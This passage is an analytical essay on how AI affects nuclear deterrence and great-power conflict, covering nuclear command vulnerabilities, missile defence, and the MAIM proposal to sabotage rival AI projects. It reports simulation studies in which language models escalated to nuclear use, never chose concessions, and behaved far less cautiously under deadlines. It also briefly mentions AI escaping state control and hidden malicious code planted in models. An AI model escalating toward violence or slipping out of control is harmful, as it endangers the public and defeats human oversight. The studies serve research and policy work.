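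The effects of a successful cyberattack would probably also be temporary. Engineers could restore communications within hours or days, so the attacker would have to destroy the target's weapons or overthrow its government before then. The attacker would also have to rely on malicious code that it had never been able to test on the target's systems.

Some defences against a cyberattack create new dangers. Fearon notes that crews could prevent a hacker from redirecting missiles by programming them before launch to need no further contact, but that this would be dangerous. A government that feared losing contact with its submarines might also let their captains fire on their own authority. Both measures would make retaliation more certain but a mistaken launch harder to stop.

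### Missile defence

The United States is building Golden Dome, a network of satellites, interceptors and other weapons intended to protect the whole country from missiles. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* puts its expected cost at $185 billion, with the first parts due by 2028 and the full system in 2035. Several companies involved are supplying AI to track threats and process data.

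Even an excellent shield might not be good enough. If it stopped 99% of warheads, ten of every 1,000 would still get through, and a rival could double that number by building twice as many warheads. Fearon expects rivals to use decoys and hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. They could also avoid the shield by smuggling small bombs into the country or hiding them near its ports. He points out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

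A shield would be much more useful to a state that struck first. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them. A shield that stopped 90% of the remaining 50 would let through five. Five nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe, and the threat of them would probably deter most governments. But the rival would see that its retaliation could shrink from 1,000 warheads to five, and would want more weapons or a faster way to launch them.

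American plans also blur the line between defence and attack. The general in charge of Golden Dome has said it will include "left of launch" operations, according to The New Republic, which means attacking missiles before they take off, by hacking, sabotage or bombing. Russia and China have jointly objected. An American official may see such an attack as a way to stop one missile from North Korea, but a Russian or Chinese planner has to consider whether the same tools could help disarm Russia or China. AI worsens this security dilemma if it makes the tools more effective.

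### Does AGI justify racing or striking first?

Fearon concludes that even superintelligence is unlikely to make a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence reliable. If he is right, the first country to build AGI would not gain control over other nuclear powers, so fear of coming second would not justify an intensive arms race or attacks on a rival's AI projects. He still expects AGI to bring dangerous changes, because states may respond to better targeting with new weapons and riskier ways of deploying them.

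His argument is strongest when the defender has time to adapt. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI improves an attacker's abilities with how fast other states can respond. If the attacker's abilities improve faster, a nuclear force may be unusually vulnerable for months or years. Rivals would notice if a country filled the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice if it started using better software to analyse data it already had. A state could then lose its protection without knowing it, or suspect that it had when nothing had changed. Even if AI progressed quickly, an attacker's armed forces would still need time to test new systems and retrain people.

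Retaliation deters governments because they have cities and leaders to lose. States also have more reason than individuals to avoid using biological weapons, because an outbreak could spread to their own populations. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups getting mass-casualty weapons. The threat of retaliation offers much less protection against them, because a person who wants to spread a disease may not expect to survive. If AGI let anyone make a deadly, contagious pathogen, and one person in 100 million wanted to, there would be about 80 such people in the world.

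AI might also help researchers develop vaccines and antidotes. Terrorists have had serious difficulty making biological agents in large quantities and spreading them, and experts disagree about whether people can deliberately design an effective pandemic pathogen. Fearon sees a chance for the United States and China to cooperate, since neither wants terrorists to have such weapons. But controls are hard to design when the same research produces medicines. The comparison suggests that nuclear-armed governments may gain more safety by spending another billion dollars on protection against disease than on reaching AGI a few weeks sooner.

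### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to launch a planned first strike just because AI has improved its odds of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants a gunfight, but each might shoot because he thinks the other, equally afraid, is about to shoot him.

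This would be preemption in the strict sense, unlike an attack that stems from a commitment problem. Suppose a state loses 60 if it strikes first, because the rival retaliates with its surviving weapons. It loses 100 if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If the state waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability of an attack, so it should strike if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely.

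Now suppose AI-guided targeting lowers the loss from striking first to 30, so the threshold falls to 30%. A leader who thinks an attack is 40% likely would have waited before but should now strike. The rival knows this. Its own threshold may still be 60%, but if it now thinks an attack is 65% likely instead of 40%, it should strike too, even though its own weapons have not improved.

AI could also make a state more willing to wait. The threshold for striking first is the state's losses if it strikes first divided by its losses if it is struck. If better protection reduced the losses from being struck from 100 to 80, and the losses from striking first stayed at 60, the threshold would rise from 60% to 75%. Protecting its forces also gives a rival less to gain from attacking first, so both sides have more reason to wait.

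The example treats a certain loss of 60 as equal to a 60% chance of losing 100. Real leaders may prefer to wait even if the chance of the larger loss is much higher, because waiting might avoid nuclear war, while striking guarantees one. But the example still holds if AI works less well than leaders think. Rendall and colleagues accept that fears of a disarming strike may be unjustified, but argue that they could still make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

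### Offence and defence as investment grows

Whether striking first becomes easier depends on how the offence–defence balance changes as both sides use more AI. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) presents simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in which growing investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. On land, an army with few troops cannot guard its whole border, so an invader can concentrate its forces and break through a gap. With enough troops, the defender can close the gaps.

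A simplified example shows the same pattern for hacking. A program has 100 flaws. The attacker and defender search for them independently, each with the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
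| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

As attackers and defenders both search harder for software flaws, the attacker at first has more flaws to use, but eventually has almost none. If this applied to nuclear command systems, AI might make them less safe for some years and then safer than they are today. But this depends on both sides searching equally well. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender only 50%, the attacker can still use 45% of them. A rich state that checks its software with the best models would get through the dangerous period sooner than a poor nuclear power that could not.

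The pattern may not apply to hidden weapons. More satellites make them easier to find and more decoys make them harder to find, so the result depends partly on which are cheaper. Winter-Levy notes that many ways of hiding require little technology. A state that could build ten convincing decoys for the price of one satellite might preserve its deterrent against a much richer rival, unless AI could recognise the decoys from details that their makers could not copy.

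### Less time to decide

AI can also make a crisis more dangerous without improving any weapon. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that faster warfare will leave people less time for judgement. Commanders under pressure may have to choose from an algorithm's list of options, and that list could leave out a creative way to end the crisis. Kimball also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement.

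A very accurate warning system can still mislead people who trust it too much. Suppose an AI system checks every day whether a rival is preparing to attack. It detects 99% of real preparations and gives a false alarm on 1% of peaceful days. If the chance that the rival is preparing to attack on an ordinary day is one in 10,000, only about 1% of alarms are correct. A leader who heard that the system was "99% accurate" might think an attack was almost certain and cross the 60% threshold by mistake.

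If leaders in a serious crisis already see a 5% chance of an attack that day, the same alarm should raise their estimate to about 84%. The system would therefore put the most pressure on leaders when they had the least time to check it. Each side's response to an alarm, such as sending submarines to sea, might also set off the other side's system.

AI might instead give leaders more time by spotting danger earlier, or show them that a worrying event is harmless. Officials of Rhombus Power, an American company that sells military forecasts, say its software helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for preparations for nuclear escalation. The New Republic also reports that about 25,000 of the roughly 32,000 predictions the software made in 2023, or 78%, were accurate. Predictions with that accuracy may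 be useful to an analyst who can check each one, but they are too unreliable to justify a nuclear decision.

### Automated command and the pledges against it

A government that feared an attack on its leaders or communications might let a machine order retaliation. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent, and think automation could appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. That lack of control would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

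Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* compares the wording of these pledges. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration made a similar commitment in May 2026. The 2024 joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

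This difference could matter if an AI system interpreted the warning data, rejected most of the possible responses and offered a president three options, with five minutes to choose. A person would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which would satisfy the 2024 statement. The American, British and French wording might also require people to be involved in preparing the information, but it does not specify how involved they must be. Kimball considers human control necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or a way to check compliance.

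The two largest AI powers have since made a broader but equally vague commitment. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Such pledges make it politically harder to automate a launch openly, but they do little to limit what AI does before a leader is asked to decide.

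### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

AI systems that advise leaders in a crisis might recommend escalation. An early experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, summarised in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), put five language models in control of countries in simulated 14-day crises. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear use, and the researchers could not predict when.

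Payne used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from what they had announced. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

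| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the nuclear threats and attacks.

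Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much less cautious. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but in the eight games with one, it won six and reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time. A developer that had tested the model only in crises without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

Nuclear-level actions in the game also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. If each nuclear action has a 10% chance of an accident, there is a 65% chance of at least one accident in ten actions, so even leaders who want to keep a nuclear conflict limited may fail.

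Payne's rules may explain part of the escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Models that tried to win therefore had a reason to escalate, and they had no real population to protect. By contrast, in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players control two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute, and the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. This surprised the researchers, who had expected escalation after reading Rivera's and Payne's results. They argue that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

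In a much larger test, AI models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crisis escalation. They varied which country the model advised and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time but nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time.

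These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, because his games required many decisions. The two sides made an average of about 31 choices per game. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use each time, the chance of at least one use in a game that long would be 47%. The length of his games could therefore explain some of the difference between the two studies, and deadlines and rewards for escalation might explain much of the rest.

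The models in the larger test were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Across all models, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference may not reflect bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. They had no human answers for comparison, so the test cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than experts.

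Such tests can show that a model changes its advice when the wording, the deadline or the country changes, or even when the question is simply repeated. An armed force should want to know this before it uses the model. The tests can't give the probability of a real nuclear war, because a leader would have human advisers, could reject the AI's advice and would face real deaths. Developers have released newer models since these tests, which may behave differently.

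### Human players in a Taiwan crisis

Games with human experts provide the missing comparison, at least for a conventional crisis. The Hoover Institution (2023) designed one about a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in 2026, and told players the scenario was "not outside the realm of the possible". *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president after small Chinese militia boats gathered around a US aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait.

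Players first recommended how to respond and when the navy could use a new AI weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was less accurate, and they varied how well its crew was trained. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews. Finally, the teams responded to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

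China's attitude had a detectable effect on the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. If real officials behaved the same way, they might allow the use of an unreliable weapon about as readily as a reliable one. However, players are not responsible for real lives, and most of these experts had an American perspective, so Chinese officials might respond differently.

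Lamparth and colleagues also had three older OpenAI models simulate teams of players. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o chose nine. The models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. Whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated discussions also lacked the disagreement that might lead a real team to reconsider a dangerous plan.

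## Sabotage and strikes on AI data centres

A government that fears a rival's AI project but doesn't want a nuclear war could try to sabotage the project. It might hack the project's computers, bribe an engineer or bomb a data centre. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to do this if a rival seems close to superintelligence, and think the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace.

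### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to deter states from seeking dominance through superintelligence, but not from ordinary AI development. Mazarr notes that they combine MAIM with policies to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips from spreading uncontrollably and to stay competitive in AI.

A state that built superintelligence and controlled it could subdue other countries. If it lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. Either way, other states would want to stop the project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja add that even allies would have reason to worry, since an AI that escaped a friendly government's control would endanger them too.

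A state could take increasingly severe actions against a rival's AI projects. The mildest is espionage to learn what the rival is doing. The next is covert sabotage, in which a hacker or an insider tampers with a training run to make the model worse. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power supplies are more severe, followed by physical strikes on data centres. Delaney, who describes what China might do to the United States, adds more extreme steps, such as assassinating leading researchers and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the country, where its electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics over a wide area. He thinks China is much less likely to take the extreme steps than the mild ones.

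MAIM's supporters claim that it already exists, because states can sabotage each other's AI projects and would do so if they felt threatened enough. They also claim that governments should preserve it and make it more stable through agreed limits, inspections and clear warnings. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second if they think sabotage is likely but would lead to war.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers avoid war because each could survive a first strike and retaliate. But under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they call "preemption", though strictly speaking those efforts were prevention. The renewed war with Iran in 2026 makes their example less reassuring.

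### Why data centres are vulnerable

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could easily sabotage today's frontier projects. Training a frontier model takes hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that draws 1,000 megawatts has to release about that much heat through large, exposed cooling equipment. An attacker could stop the chips by damaging this equipment or the site's power supply. Delaney suggests that China could secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage connections to the grid.

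Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which also gives hackers and spies opportunities. They think powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller are more sceptical about physical attacks. In an earlier critique of MAIM, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both views can be right, because they concern different aims. An attacker may need to hit only one or two sites to interrupt a single training run, but to stop a whole country's progress it has to hit nearly every large site, or the developer can move its work elsewhere.

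If a developer spreads its work evenly across ten sites and loses one, a training run that would have taken 90 days takes 100. If it loses nine, the run takes 900 days. The largest runs currently need many chips close together, so losing the biggest site could cause a longer delay than these figures suggest. If developers learn to train one model across many distant sites, attackers will gain less from each strike.

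### Could a rival see the danger in time?

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that any plan to stop superintelligence by force assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect early enough to prevent what comes next. Hendrycks and Khoja think an "intelligence recursion" is such a level. They define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development", in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement.

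How much warning this would give depends on how quickly the recursion produces superintelligence. Suppose a rival needs three months to detect the recursion and one month to decide and attack. If the recursion takes a year, the rival has eight months to spare, but if it takes three weeks, the attack comes too late. David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier limit if this one came too late.

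Delaney points out that China may miss its chance to act if progress is too fast, and that the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking if progress is too slow. MAIM therefore matters most if the change takes between a few months and a few years.

A rival also has to work out what a data centre is doing, and satellite photographs can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or designing a new model. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that future projects might use underground or widely scattered computers. Even if a project were public, a foreign government might not be able to tell how dangerous its AI was. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

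Spies could supply some of the missing information. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that American companies could keep its spies out. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, so they wouldn't first need to be convinced that superintelligence was near. But stolen files show only what a project has done so far, and Delaney notes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development.

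Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think poor information would make MAIM dangerous as well as ineffective. Each side would study the other's AI projects almost to the point of paranoia, and could easily mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that bad intelligence could cause an early or mistaken attack, but say the race to superintelligence creates this risk whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

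The fear would exist even without MAIM. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects may find it harder to ignore an ambiguous report, because doing nothing would make its promise look empty. MAIM could therefore make sabotage based on such a report more likely.

### Where is the red line?

Progress towards superintelligence may have no moment as easy to recognise as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", meaning that a state can reach a forbidden goal in steps that are each too small to justify a response. If a developer increased its compute by 10% every month, no single month's increase would look alarming, but after two years it would have almost ten times as much.

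The proposed limit on fully autonomous research has the same weakness. A company might let AI do half of its research, then 80%, then 95%, while a few people still approved the results. A rival would have to decide whether those people were really in charge. Hendrycks and Khoja think a fleet of AIs engineering the next generation without human help would clearly cross the limit, but a company could stop just short of that and still get most of the benefit.

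They also argue that deterrence doesn't require an exact limit. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

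These comparisons support vague limits on events that everyone can recognise. Both governments would know that a power grid had failed or a jet had crossed a border, even if they disagreed about how to respond, but with AI they might disagree about whether anything had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this point, saying that a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too empty to influence anyone.

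Early sabotage could show where the limit lies. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. But the most secret sabotage makes a poor warning. If a hacker quietly degrades a training run, the developer may blame a software fault and try again. For the sabotage to serve as a warning, the attacker has to reveal what it did, which invites retaliation and helps the victim fix the weakness.

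### Would sabotage delay the project for long enough?

Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. A strike on a major data centre might achieve this, since the owner would have to replace buildings, power equipment and chips. A cyberattack might achieve much less, because developers save copies of a model during training and can usually restart from the last good copy if an attack destroys a week's work.

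Doubt about a model could cause a longer delay than physical damage. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or claim to have done so. If the United States couldn't rule this out, it might not dare to use the model to direct weapons or defend military networks, even though every chip still worked.

The United States could respond by building hardened underground data centres or spreading its training across more sites. Delaney notes that such defences would take a lot of money, effort and time, and that China might catch up in the meantime. The threat of sabotage could therefore slow the leading country even if no attack took place.

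The effect of a delay also depends on the size of the leader's advantage. Chinese open-weight models are currently about three months behind the best public American ones. If sabotage delayed American developers by six months and China kept going, China would be about three months ahead, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage Chinese projects. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked while continuing to race ahead. He also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI. China would then be using sabotage to force a joint slowdown rather than to win.

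Theft could also reduce a rival's lead without damaging anything. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably a form of MAIM, because it closes the gap between the two countries. A government that could steal its rival's best model would have less reason to bomb a data centre. But if it had less compute than its rival, it would still run fewer copies of the model, and the theft would give one more government a dangerous model.

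### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a state gains little by giving up its project under threat, because the project is the main thing it would lose if the rival carried out the threat. It might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

A simple model shows when this objection holds. Let *V* be the value of completing the project, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *L* any further loss that the sabotage causes. Giving up is worth nothing. Continuing is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *sL*, so the state should continue if

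*s* < *V*/(*V* + *L*)

If *L* is zero, the state should continue unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If *V* is 100 and *L* is 25, it should continue if the chance of successful sabotage is below 80%. If it also has to spend 20 on defences, whether or not anyone attacks, the threshold falls to 64%. If giving up would also bring a deal worth 30, because the rival agreed to stop too, the threshold falls further to 40%. The threat of sabotage therefore deters the state much more when the rival also offers to stop.

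Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue its AI project, because the state would have to divert money from research to defence. It would also reveal its hostile intentions by refusing talks and inspections. They doubt that any state expecting such resistance would continue regardless of the consequences.

Deterrence also requires the target to believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might expect them to make that choice. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

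American leaders would also have reasons to back down. Delaney argues that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world with AI. A president could present a slowdown as a response to the dangers of AI rather than a surrender to China. But other officials might call any concession weak, even if it served the country's interests.

The threat could also fail if the attack came too late, because, as Mazarr notes, a state that already had superintelligence could use it to block the attack. A government that expected this might speed up its AI development to shorten the period when it is vulnerable, which is the opposite of what MAIM's supporters want.

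Cyber sabotage is the most credible step on the escalation ladder, because states already hack each other and can deny responsibility. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the attacker, since a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back regardless of who is responsible. That may be true, but an end to the attacks is harder to negotiate when the attacker is unknown. Physical strikes on the American or Chinese mainland are much less credible in peacetime, because the attacker would risk nuclear war for a delay of uncertain length.

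Sabotage might also narrow the gap between states without helping the weaker one build anything. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't compete in AI by other means. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in that position might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's AI projects or stealing its models. Sabotage is therefore a poor way to level power, because it weakens the strong state but leaves the weak one just as poor and more exposed to retaliation.

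### Would a stable version of MAIM be better than a race?

To make MAIM stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss limits, agree how they would escalate, and let outsiders check what data centres are doing. They also advise against some kinds of protection for AI projects, because a rival might see heavy fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance. Delaney lists further steps for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race. The United States could build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It could also forgo the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and use hackers instead of missiles.

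If security at an American laboratory were weak enough for Chinese spies to enter and check on its research, they could probably also steal the model, and so might other states or criminals. Weak security therefore conflicts with the policy of keeping dangerous AI from spreading, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also support. Inspections that revealed only how a data centre used its chips would avoid some of this problem, but both governments would have to consent.

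Mazarr also thinks MAIM contradicts the lesson of the Cold War, that nuclear deterrence was most stable when neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM keeps both sides permanently ready to strike first on the basis of uncertain intelligence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so he sees little need for such a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect much more abrupt progress once AI automates its own development. This difference explains much of their disagreement about MAIM.

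Delaney suggests comparing three outcomes. In the first, sabotage leads to a nuclear war. In the second, it leads to a joint slowdown, which leaves more time to make AI safe but means sharing the future with China. In the third, China doesn't interfere and the United States races ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American official values a nuclear war at −100, unsafe AI at 0, a safe future shared with China at 80, and a safe future led by the United States at 100. If the official thinks the chance of producing safe AI is 80% with a slowdown but only 50% with a race, the slowdown is worth 64 on average and the race 50. MAIM is then better than a race only if its chance of causing a nuclear war is below about 8.5%.

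Someone who considered nuclear war much worse than this would accept far less risk, while those who thought a race would almost certainly produce uncontrollable AI might accept more. The choice therefore depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, a technical question that military strategists can't answer.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaged the third, in Bahrain, with a nearby strike. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

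The attacks came the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes them as part of a much larger barrage of drones and missiles against the UAE, Bahrain and other Gulf states. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the US military, according to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*.

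Amazon reported structural damage and power failures at its data centres after Iranian drone strikes. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) adds that firefighting caused water damage at some sites. A drone can therefore put a data centre out of action without destroying its servers.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The UAE region had three, and the strikes took two of them offline. This design protects well against accidents. If each zone had a 1% chance of failing on a given day and failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about one day in 3,400. The design protects less well against a deliberate attack, because an enemy with enough drones can attack two zones at once.

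The attacks also disrupted services for ordinary customers. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes outages in banking and payments. Ride-hailing, food delivery and business software also suffered. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but that the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its work.

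Amazon's engineers began restoring services at once, but the company warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Ten days after the first strikes, services in the affected regions were still unreliable. Iran hit the sites several more times during the war. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, written during a truce, reports that Amazon expected to take months to fully restore the two regions.

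The strikes support part of the argument for MAIM, because Iran, which has no frontier AI developer, put an American company's data centres out of action for a long time with fairly simple weapons. They also show that building AI infrastructure abroad carries a cost that the baseline of Carnegie's model of data-centre finances left out. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries that want to harm their rivals.

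But Iran's strikes did not test MAIM. American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing Iran, so hitting Amazon's sites added little to the danger it faced. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Tennessee during peacetime, by contrast, could start a war between nuclear powers. Iran also hit sites in small neighbouring countries, within easy range of its drones, while China would have to strike the American mainland, far beyond the range of such weapons.

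The attackers' aims also differ. Iran could succeed by disrupting services, frightening investors or making the war more expensive, even if Amazon later repaired everything. A state trying to prevent superintelligence would fail if the developer had a copy of its model elsewhere and enough spare chips to continue. An outage disrupts bank payments within minutes, but pausing a training run for a week delays the developer by only that week. The Gulf strikes therefore show that data centres are fragile, but not that an attacker could halt a well-protected AI programme or would dare to try.

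### Stokes's proposal to rehearse an intervention

Most writers on MAIM imagine China trying to stop an American project. Jacob Stokes considered the reverse in *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026. One of his nine main recommendations is that Washington hold an exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese effort to build AGI.

The recommendation is for a rehearsal, and it does not specify the intervention. Press coverage was more dramatic. Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, put the most extreme option in the headline. Stokes did say, at an online event about his proposals, that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, which could include espionage and strikes on Chinese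 data centres.

Stokes divides the path to AGI into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing it, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. An American intervention to stop China would make most sense in the second phase, but officials may not recognise that phase when it comes. In an exercise, they might receive a report that a Chinese laboratory had automated most of its research, but analysts would be only 60% confident in it. The officials would have to decide whether to wait, ask for talks, hack the laboratory or prepare a strike. The exercise could reveal, before a real crisis, that they disagree about what evidence they need.

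Besides the exercise, Stokes's proposals include better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models. If these worked, an American president would be less likely to attack because of a false report.

Delaney offers some support for such planning, arguing that people who prefer MAIM to a race should want governments to prepare plans in advance, so that leaders who suddenly decide to stop a rival have better options than an improvised attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress. A public rehearsal of such an attack would make the American promise harder to believe, because Chinese officials can't easily tell an exercise that tests whether to intervene from preparation to intervene.

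A private exercise would alarm China less, but it would also deter China less, because China can't respond to a plan it doesn't know about. Washington would therefore have to choose between learning how its own officials would behave and warning China. Stokes's recommendation is easiest to defend if the aim is to learn and the possible answers include not intervening.

### What players do in AI crisis games

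RAND has run exercises on related decisions. In its Day After AGI series, participants act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They have to recommend how the government should respond to a scenario that is both an immediate emergency and a sign of where AI may be heading.

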